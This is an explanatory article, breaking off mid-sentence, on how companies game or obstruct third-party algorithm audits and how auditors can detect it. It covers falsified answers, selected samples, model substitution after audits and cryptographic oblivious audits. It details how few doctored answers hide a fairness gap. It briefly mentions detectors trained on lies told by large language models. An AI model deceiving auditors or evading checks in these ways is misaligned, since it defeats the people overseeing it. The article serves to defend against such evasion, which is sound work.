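# How Companies Can Obstruct or Game Third-Party Algorithm Audits, and the Contracts and Laws Meant to Prevent It

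## What a third-party algorithm audit is and why a company might obstruct one

An algorithm audit is a structured check of an automated system against stated criteria. An auditor might test whether a hiring tool turns away one racial group more often than another, or whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. Regulators, customers and the public use the results to judge systems they cannot inspect themselves. Private companies own most of these systems and usually decide who may inspect them, what the inspectors may see, and for how long.

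*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional classification of audits. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner checks the product or hires someone to do so, typically to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor runs the system checks it.

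Writers disagree about where that last category ends. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves it for organisations with no contract with the developer, which excludes a consultancy the company hires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access to the system, which excludes a journalist testing it from an ordinary account. A broad definition includes both, and it is then useful to distinguish commissioned auditors, who work under an agreement with the audited company, from uncommissioned ones, who do not. Commissioned auditors generally see more, but they risk losing a client. Raji and colleagues argue that if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the findings, the result may be indistinguishable in practice from a first-party audit.

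### What auditors get to see

Access varies separately from independence. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

- Black-box access: the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.
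- White-box access: the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), and can retrain it to see what it might do.
- "Outside-the-box" access: the auditor gets the surrounding material, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

Auditors also need time and access to a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

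An auditor with only black-box access depends on the company for all its evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing in part that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company sends the auditor's questions to the same system its users get and answers them the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

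### One audit from contract to publication

The start-up pymetrics sold employers a screening tool in which job applicants played short computer games. A model trained on how the employer's own strong performers had played then recommended some of the applicants. The company told clients that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which the pass rate of the least successful sex or racial group should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. In 2020 a team from Northeastern University checked that claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes the process in enough detail to show what the company controlled at each step.

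The two sides signed a contract in March 2020 that set the scope of the audit. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, how pymetrics calculated it or which groups it compared, and not to look at combinations of race and sex, such as Black men. They also did not assess whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which they considered beyond their expertise.

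An audit's result can depend on its scope. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later obtained records of about 4 million applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their findings. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, well within the four-fifths rule. But when the positions were analyzed separately, 10.62% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This does not refute the Northeastern audit, which examined whether the company's code tested each model against a reference group before release, while Bommasani and colleagues studied actual applicants.

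pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. It also supplied the computing power.

The company had almost complete control over the evidence. Its staff gave the auditors internal manuals, source code, eight notebooks (files that combine code with its results) and a day of introductions. Seven of the notebooks came from finished client projects, and pymetrics itself drew five of those at random from the previous six months. The auditors did all their analysis on a virtual machine (a rented remote computer) that pymetrics had set up to keep its code from leaking. A company that wanted to deceive the auditors could have chosen those five notebooks selectively or loaded different code onto the machine.

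The auditors, however, controlled the tests. pymetrics knew which product they would examine and that they might use fake data, but the auditors kept their methods secret and would not say why they wanted extra datasets. They fed the code rigged client data to try to get a biased model past the fairness checks, but could not. At the end, they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model and saw that the process matched the code they had studied.

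Wilson and colleagues still list the company's good faith as an assumption, rightly, because a demonstration shows only what staff do while auditors watch. Auditors commonly rely on companies' good faith. For example, in another hiring-tool audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* makes the company's representatives responsible for ensuring that the documents they submit contain no misrepresentations.

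Before publication, pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem privately, and it could review drafts, though the auditors had the final say. They concluded that the company had passed, subject to the limits of the audit's scope. The public report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits the section on model training. The auditors removed it at the company's request because it revealed proprietary details, and they refer readers to a sanitised version in the academic paper, whose authors include four pymetrics employees.

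*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites this audit as an example of good accountability. Raji and colleagues object that the cooperative format let the company help frame the questions. Their objection is fair, but the auditors published their contract, budget and work plan, so anyone can see what they gave up. Nothing in the published record suggests that pymetrics abused its position, though a less willing company would have had the same influence over the audit.

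### Ways to spoil an audit

Audit manipulation is any act by the company that makes the audited system look different from the one its users meet. When it makes an unfair system look fair, researchers call it fairwashing. A company can also obstruct an audit without faking anything. The main methods, very roughly in the order an auditor would run into them, are:

- Refusing or delaying access: the company says no, or says yes and delivers too late for the results to matter.
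- Narrowing the scope: it bargains away the questions it expects to fail, or bargains for an easier pass mark.
- Picking a lenient auditor: it shops around for someone likely to approve.
- Selective sampling: it hands over records chosen to look good in place of a representative sample.
- Answering auditors differently: it detects the test and behaves well for its duration, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.
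- Changing the model: it shows the auditor one version and gives users another, or alters the system partway through.
- Controlling publication: it edits, delays or buries the findings.
- Threatening legal action: it sends lawyers after an outside auditor, or closes the accounts the auditor works from.

Auditors notice some of these at once. A team that has received a lawyer's letter knows it, and can say so in public. Selective sampling and special answers leave the auditor with a clean-looking result and no reason to complain. Lenient auditors are hard to spot from outside as well, and the commercial pressure towards them is real enough that a working auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asked for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. (He would gain from such rules, of course.)

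### When obstruction pays

Suppose a company faces an audit that its system would do badly in. Honest cooperation costs it an amount C, in leaked secrets and staff time, and ends in a poor report. Obstruction saves C and brings a gain G, the value of having a better report. But there is a probability p that someone catches the company, in which case it pays a fine F and suffers other losses L, such as cancelled contracts and lawsuits. If it cares only about expected money, it will obstruct when

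G + C > p(F + L)

G can be substantial because a good report helps sell the product. pymetrics commissioned its report to distribute it to clients. G also includes the money the company saves by skipping repairs. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) models a company that falsifies some answers because fixing the system would cost more.

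An audit can also expose a company's secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator with grey-box access could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and how one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Someone inside the company has to set up the accounts and supervise the visit.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and serve only to show how the terms interact.

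| Situation | G | C | p | F | L | G + C | p(F + L) | Does obstruction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Much better detection | 5 | 1 | 25% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | No |
| Larger fine | 5 | 1 | 10% | 60 | 10 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Larger other losses | 5 | 1 | 10% | 20 | 45 | 6 | 6.5 | No |
| Free access | 5 | 0 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
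| Somewhat better detection | 5 | 1 | 18% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Somewhat better detection and free access | 5 | 0 | 18% | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5.4 | No |

A remedy can therefore raise p, F or L, or lower C. Cheaper access alone does not deter this company, because G by itself exceeds the expected penalty, but it reduces the chance of detection needed to deter it.

For falsified answers, p can be calculated. Suppose the auditor already knows the true answers to k of its n questions, perhaps from asking them on the public version of the service, and the company cannot tell which ones they are. If the company falsifies m of the n answers, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − m/n)^k, according to Godinot and colleagues. With 2 false answers among 400, the auditor catches the company about 10% of the time if it knows 20 of the true answers, and about 63% of the time if it knows 200.

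A fine adds nothing to the right-hand side if nobody imposes it, however large the statute makes it. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since July 2023. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied 116 of these audits in *Auditing the Audits* and knew of no enforcement action under the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen, for example, if an official-looking certificate raised G while p stayed near zero.

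The inequality is a simplification. The chance of a fine usually differs from the chance of a scandal, and an employee who tidies up a dataset may be protecting a bonus without considering the firm's expected losses. The terms also affect one another. The pymetrics virtual machine lowered C by keeping the code from leaking, but it also meant that the auditors worked on a computer the company had set up, which, if anything, lowered p.

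### Bad faith, legitimate refusal and honest error

If a company has nothing to hide, G is zero, but the company will still refuse an audit whenever C is greater than p(F + L). An outsider who sees only the refusal therefore cannot tell whether the company fears the findings or the cost of giving an auditor access.

Giving auditors access can also harm people outside the company, so a company may have reasons beyond its own convenience to refuse. Applicants' records contain private information, and a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may be unsuitable for wide publication. It also accepts that companies should be able to correct factual errors in draft findings, as long as they don't use this to steer the conclusions.

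This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such redactions would depend on politics and commerce, not on technical questions. Her worry is reasonable because a finding about a security flaw is both unfavourable and security-sensitive.

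Gerchick and colleagues also found mistakes in some of the New York audits, where selection rates did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, even though both numbers were in the same table. Some audits used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. Employers and auditors also posted new reports at the old web address, overwriting the previous year's. Carelessness would explain all of this, but so would a wish to leave little for anyone to check.

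Missing data can fit all three explanations. In 83% of the New York audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Applicants may have skipped the question, or an employer may have withheld the answers, either to protect applicants' privacy or because the answers would have revealed a disparity. The published table looks the same in each case. For audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 28% of the reported ratios fell below four-fifths if those applicants resembled the known ones, and that 70% could under the worst assumption.

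An auditor can test a company's motives, which such a table doesn't show, by changing the terms of access and seeing how the company responds. Charnock and colleagues list ways to make access safer, including temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let an auditor analyse a model without copying it. A company worried about leaks should accept one of these or propose another. If it refuses every arrangement that would protect its secrets, C becomes a poor explanation for the refusal and G a better one.

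## Proofs and simulations of faked answers and selected samples

Researchers have studied faked answers mostly through proofs and simulations. They model a company that wants to pass an audit without fixing its system, work out the least it would have to falsify, and test ways of catching it. A proof holds for every company that fits its assumptions. A simulation gives numerical results, but only for a company programmed to cheat. Neither measures how often real companies cheat, so each detection rate below is the chance of catching a company that is already cheating.

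### How few answers hide a gap

Most of this work measures unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that gets a favourable decision minus the share of the other group that does. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of these shares instead. For pymetrics' models, the gap between white and Black applicants across all positions combined was 5.8 percentage points, and the ratio was about 0.90. An auditor with black-box access chooses a tolerance, ε, sends n queries, and fails the system if the gap in the answers is larger than ε.

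Suppose the auditor sends 400 queries, 200 about each group. Changing one refusal to an approval moves that group's rate by 1/200, or half a point. A company that is 1 point over the tolerance therefore has to change 2 answers, and a company that is 10 points over has to change 20. In their August 2026 paper on oblivious audits, Godinot and colleagues prove the general rule. The company must change at least

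(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap and n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group.

A company can hide a disparity by changing fewer answers when the groups are uneven in size. If only 40 of the 400 queries concern the smaller group, each changed answer there moves the group's rate by 2.5 points, so 4 changes hide a 10-point excess.

The rule assumes that the company can override individual answers without retraining its model. This is the worst case for the auditor, but it is realistic because the company runs the interface. A company that had to retrain might need to change more answers.

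### Checking some of the answers in secret

An auditor can catch false answers by mixing in some queries whose true answers it already has. The formula given earlier for the chance of catching the company assumed that it could not recognise these verified queries. Godinot and colleagues also allow for a company that sometimes can:

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

As before, the company falsifies m of its n answers, and the auditor has k verified queries. The new term, q, is the probability that the company cannot tell a verified query from any other. If the company can recognise all the verified queries, q is 0, and it answers them truthfully.

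With k = 20 and q = 1, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a company that falsifies 2 of the 400 answers, as in the earlier example. If the company falsifies 20, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. (The formula allows the same answer to be checked more than once. With 20 different queries, the exact chances are 9.8% and 65%.) Smaller deceptions are harder to catch, but they also hide less.

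If the company can pick out half of the verified queries, q falls to 0.5 and the 64% falls to 40%.

A longer audit does not help unless the auditor also verifies more queries. With 4,000 queries, hiding a 1-point excess takes 20 false answers instead of 2, but that is still one answer in 200, and an auditor that verifies 20 queries still catches the company about 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting the 10-point excess, the auditor would have to verify about 60 queries. For the 1-point excess in a 400-query audit, it would have to verify more than 300, and would then hardly need the company's answers.

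With the uneven split of 360 and 40, the company falsifies only 4 answers, all about the smaller group, and an auditor who spreads 20 verified queries over the whole audit catches it 18% of the time. Putting all 20 in the smaller group would raise this to 88%. But if the company guessed that the auditor would do this, it could falsify answers about the larger group instead, though it would need to falsify 36.

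Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from the company's public service or from crowd workers. The public service seems the better source, because crowd workers supply the correct answer, which an honest but inaccurate model may not give. The formula also holds only if the system always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots often don't, so a single mismatch there would prove little.

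### Hiding the questions

In the examples so far, the company knows which 400 answers the auditor will count. It can change just enough of them and, unless a verified query exposes it, be sure of passing. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose takes that knowledge away:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of questions, the candidate set. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
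2. The company answers every question on the list and keeps the answers to itself. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a kind of fingerprint that commits the company to those answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks its real audit questions at random from the list and slips in a few verified ones.
4. To fetch an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted pointer to it. The company combines the pointer with its whole table of answers, without being able to read the pointer, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can open.
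5. The auditor checks a mathematical proof that the results came from the table the company committed to. This stops the company from changing its answers partway through. The auditor then calculates the gap as usual.

Cryptographers call the fourth step private information retrieval. It protects the company too, because the auditor learns only the answers it fetches and so sees no more of a proprietary model than in an ordinary audit.

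The company can still falsify answers, but it has to do so across the whole candidate set without knowing which ones will count. If it changes just enough to bring the gap in the whole set down to the tolerance, the gap in the auditor's random sample is about as likely to land above the tolerance as below it. To be safer, the company has to overcorrect. Godinot and colleagues prove that it is safe enough if it brings the gap in the candidate set below the tolerance by a margin of

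√(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

where δ is the risk of failing that the company will accept. With 200 queries per group and a 5% risk, the margin is 21 points, which is wider than most auditors' entire tolerance. The bound is cautious and a thinner margin would often do. Still, not knowing the sample costs the company extra false answers, and each one is another chance for a verified query to expose it.

They tested the idea on three public datasets: credit card defaults, US court records from a study of the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, and HateDay, a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. A simulated company tried to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and the company had a one-in-five chance of recognising a verified query (q = 0.8). The table shows five of their seven comparisons, each with 50 verified queries.

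| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
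| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection nearly doubles in the harder cases, but this overstates the auditor's gain. In all seven comparisons, the safety margin from the formula was wider than the tolerance, so no amount of falsifying could have achieved that margin. The simulated company instead erased its whole gap rather than half of it, which takes twice the share of false answers. A company willing to risk failing the fairness test could falsify the same share as in an ordinary audit, run the same risk of being caught by the verified queries, and pass the test about half the time. The auditor still gains, because in the ordinary audit the company would pass that test every time.

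The HateDay row shows that the protocol helps little when the gap is tiny (under 1 point here) and one group is small (8% of the data). Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets and balanced samples for this reason. They also suggest that the auditor could make the company answer for the smallest group first. Any later falsification would then have to fall on the larger groups, where it takes more false answers to move the rate.

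The cryptography is fast. Fetching one answer took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for roughly a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. These times exclude preparation, when the company has to run its model on the entire candidate set. The company doesn't need to change its model, and the same method works for other measures of fairness, such as the gap between two groups' true positive rates.

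The protocol needs someone with the power to impose it. It also needs a candidate set that resembles the company's real users, because the company knows every question in it and could behave well on those alone. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the protocol as a proof of concept. An auditor could avoid sharing the questions by running them through the model in encrypted form, but that takes far more computing and often requires adapting the model.

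### Comparing the company's interface with a second source

An auditor who can query only the interface a company built for audits cannot detect consistently faked answers, however many queries the auditor sends, because an unfair model's doctored answers can be identical to a fair model's answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* and propose comparing the audit interface with a source the company cannot doctor.

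An obvious check is to compare the audit data with the service that ordinary users see. A social network's data feed for researchers ought to match its website exactly, so a single discrepancy would be a warning, and researchers have found discrepancies on real platforms. Usually the two sources are harder to compare. The audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application page accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess each applicant's gender from the first name, and some guesses will be wrong.

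Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for this by estimating beforehand how often the guesses are wrong. The auditor counts the mismatches between the two sources and raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a threshold that wrong guesses alone would stay within 95% of the time. The auditor judges fairness separately, which is sensible because discriminating and hiding discrimination are different offences and may call for different penalties.

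Their simulation used a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Women got the favourable prediction at 24% of the men's rate. The simulated company changed unfavourable answers about women on the audit interface, and changing 32% of them was enough to raise the ratio above the required 80%. To match the two sources, the auditor used a rule that guesses gender from the last letter of a French first name and is right 94.2% of the time. Even with an honest company, the rule's errors would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it caught the dishonest company 70% of the time. With around 340 comparisons it caught the company every time, but had fewer queries left for measuring the ratio.

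How far a regulator should trust a flag depends on how many companies cheat, which the simulation cannot show. The test wrongly flags about 5% of honest companies. If 1 company in 100 cheats, then at the 70% detection rate, 10,000 audits would correctly flag 70 companies and wrongly flag 495, so about seven in eight flags would be false. If 1 company in 5 cheats, 1,400 of the 1,800 flags would be correct. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest light routine monitoring, with a larger check when something looks suspicious, which seems the right way to use a test like this.

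The method depends on two conditions that a company could undermine. First, the auditor must get its estimate of how often guesses are wrong from an independent source, such as a census. A company that supplied the estimate could overstate the error rate enough to pass off its manipulation as ordinary noise, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check would then be worthless. Second, the company must not recognise the auditor on the public service, or it could doctor those answers too. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their IP addresses and imitating ordinary users.

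The guesses also have to be accurate. In the simulations, detection improved sharply once the rule was right about 94% to 96% of the time, and below about 92% only large manipulations were detectable. A rule based on French names would have to be replaced in other countries, and for some characteristics, such as disability, it is hard to think of a rule that would be accurate enough.

### Using what the auditor already knows

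An auditor with no second source for the company's answers may still know something about the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with its own labelled examples, such as social media posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and about as accurate as a competent model's would be. Changing answers to look fair tends to make them less accurate on the auditor's examples, which can reveal the manipulation.

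The auditor has to keep its examples private. If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that are both fair and plausible, if any exist. A public benchmark, however good, therefore offers no protection.

With private examples, the chance of detection depends on how unfair the auditor's own labels are compared with the error it tolerates. If the labels are perfectly fair, doctored answers look normal and the auditor never catches the company. If even the closest set of fair answers differs from the labels by almost as much as the auditor tolerates, the auditor nearly always catches the company. The exact formula assumes that every model within the tolerance is equally likely, since the auditor has no better information.

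Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies used ordinary methods for repairing unfair models, but applied them only to the auditor's queries. Across all the set-ups, companies could disguise gaps of 10 to 20 points, which was often the model's entire unfairness.

The auditor's accuracy check limited this, but more queries did not always lower the limit. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero in one case, where the model had to say whether the person in a photograph was smiling. It never disappeared in the other three. Competent models mostly agree about smiles, so the auditor can hold the company to a strict standard. They make more mistakes about who has a job, so a company can pass off false answers as honest mistakes. Hiring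 and lending are probably closer to the employment case, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have turned out.

### Which models are harder to audit

The kind of model matters as well. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that answers truthfully during the audit and afterwards switches to a model that gives the same answers to the audited queries. They ask how much the parity gap could differ between models that agree on those queries. For a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the possible range is

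2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible queries that the auditor has already asked. The gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2. An auditor who has asked 10% of the possible queries about each group has narrowed that only to 1.8. Nothing in the formula depends on which queries the auditor chose, so no clever strategy for choosing them can beat picking at random.

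Real models are less flexible than that, so Godinot and colleagues tested four common types on three small datasets, in 500 configurations. More flexible models gave the company more room to game the audit. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were fairly easy to audit, which suggests that a company that isn't trying to cheat would often end up with an auditable model. But a company that chose the hardest configuration to audit usually lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions came from the smallest dataset, which covers 395 students.

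All of these models were far smaller than a language model, but the proof extends to models that can memorise arbitrary training data and still predict well, as many large ones can. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that let them verify a company's claims with little effort.

### Selected samples

A company that supplies records can mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. Suppose it has approved 60% of one group and 40% of another. Given enough records, it can select a sample of genuine ones in which both approval rates are 50%. The auditor might hope to detect the selection from other oddities in the sample, such as too many high earners or too few young people.

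Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, considered a company that might publish a misleading dataset as evidence of its fairness, and built an algorithm that selects one. They showed, in theory and in experiments, that the deception is hard to detect. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, point out that this holds even when the auditor knows the true distribution of the company's data. Most auditors know less than that, which makes detection harder for them.

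The result applies to samples that the company selects, not to those an auditor draws at random from complete records, so the practical lesson is to settle who draws the sample. In the pymetrics audit, the company drew it. The oblivious protocol has the auditor draw the sample but lets the company propose the set to draw from. If the auditor accepts that set without checking it, the company can still skew the sample by choosing what goes into the set.

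Le Merrer and Tredan see a wider trade-off. An auditor who knows what type of model a company uses, or what data it was trained on, can work with fewer queries. But if that information comes only from the company, the company can misstate it too. They argue that auditors should assume as little as they can, and that the law should provide ways to verify the rest, such as access to data on the company's servers.

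### What more access, data and computing power add

An auditor without an outside reference may do better if it can look inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much this helps. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a company that answers some queries with the model's response to a different, plausible input. They then trained small neural networks as detectors to tell the honest responses from the swapped ones, and varied how much access, data and computing power each detector had.

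They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, no matter how much data or computing power they had. On average, seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08. The model's last hidden layer (the stage of its calculation nearest the output) added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. Together, these gains bring the average to about 0.69, much better than guessing but too low to support an accusation over a single answer. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger detectors rarely helped.

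The coin-toss result is consistent with the 64% detection rate for 20 verified queries, because the auditor who achieved that rate already had some of the true answers and these detectors had none.

The priorities were reversed when the answers were honest and the task was to measure the parity gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors, and more computing power reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Auditors should therefore negotiate for more queries if they trust the company's answers, and otherwise negotiate for access to the internals or find a second source.

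These figures are a rough guide at best. Goyal and colleagues note that better detectors might perform better with the same resources. But their detectors learned from about 1,050 models, and the researchers knew which of the responses were honest. An auditor examining one company's system would rarely have comparable data. The simulated company also handed over genuine internals, though from the wrong input. The experiment did not test a company that also fabricates the internals, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than faking an answer.

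Detectors may also fail against methods they were not trained on. In a separate experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra training data often lowered the second score. The experiment tested lies by models, not companies, but a detector trained on simulated audit manipulation could likewise fail if a real company cheated in some other way.

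## Proofs and simulations of models changed during or between audits

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. By the time the report comes out, the company may be running a different system, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights. A chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), the settings that control how randomly it picks words, the filters around it and the numerical precision of the computation.

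An auditor needs to know both whether a system has changed and whether the change affects the audit's result. Suppose three companies' chatbots start answering differently the week after an audit. One company has released a planned update, another has rushed out a fix for a dangerous flaw, and the third has gone back to a cheap model after showing the auditor a careful, expensive one. Users of all three see new answers under the same product name. A ban on all changes would stop the third company, but it would also leave the second company's flaw in place.

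*Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds on the earlier proofs about companies that switch models after passing an audit. It gives lower bounds on the manipulation that an auditor with a fixed budget cannot rule out. These bounds depend on the budget, the imbalance between the groups and the auditor's tolerance. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) assumes that the owner may move to any model in a set of possible updates, and that the auditor must identify which ones preserve the audited property. This suggests a compromise between freezing a model and trusting its owner, in which an auditor could certify a range of updates in advance and ask for a new audit only when the company leaves that range.

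### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Most research on model substitution concerns paid APIs, where a provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. An auditor faces the same statistical problem when checking whether the public gets the model the auditor tested.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the obvious checks for model substitution and found ways around all of them. Benchmark scores reveal a switch to a much weaker model, but not to a compressed copy of the same model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 77.84% after compression to 8-bit numbers. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. A statistical test that compares two sets of answers did no better than chance when only 20% of the provider's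 answers came from the substitute model.

Exact comparison of answers also failed, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Even with the randomness switched off, which should in principle make a model give the same answer every time, commercial providers' answers over 100 prompts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. The probabilities a model assigns to each word carry more information, but they also vary with the hardware, and few providers disclose them in full.

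Later work has concentrated on separating honest variation from substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, propose a test for an auditor who has a copy of the claimed model:

1. The auditor sends a few hundred different prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. It runs its own copy over every answer and adds up how improbable the copy finds each word. It subtracts the total it would expect from a genuine answer and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each answer a score, z.
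3. It chooses the one randomness setting at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. Honest providers' unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes most of their effect.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds a limit set by running its own copy under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations.

The table gives the chance of catching a provider that substitutes 10% of its answers. Short answers have at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and long ones up to 400.

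| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 100 queries | 200 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | Short | 53% | 83% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | Long | 41% | 69% | 93% |
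| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings as the new test, had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 short-answer queries. The new test takes a few minutes on one GPU and costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

The test is least effective when the substitute is the previous release of the same model, which is what a company would use if it quietly reverted after an audit. With 200 short answers, about 20 come from the substitute, and the auditor needs at least 8 atypical answers in total to raise a flag. Closely related models often produce fewer. Detection was worse on long answers from the developer's own platform (last row), where the test caught the old release at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers.

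Six independent runs of the 200-query test would raise the detection rate in the fourth row from 33% to about 91%. But they would also raise the chance of at least one false accusation from 3.5% to about 19% for the honest Qwen provider that the test flagged most often on short answers.

Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The test flagged another service, which openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, so a flag is a reason to ask the company what changed. Services that ran heavily compressed weights usually passed short-answer audits, perhaps partly because the calibration counts some compressed versions as honest, so a pass does not rule out compression.

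An auditor without access to a model's weights needs another source of reference answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests companies that resell access to models by comparing their answers with fingerprints taken from reference services for 16 models. This works against a dishonest reseller, but if the developer itself is under audit, the reference answers come from the company under suspicion. Estimating how much traffic each substitute model handles is even harder. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that if two substitutes leave the same statistical signature, an auditor can estimate only their combined share of traffic.

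### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

Instead of inferring the version from the answers, an auditor can ask the company to commit to one:

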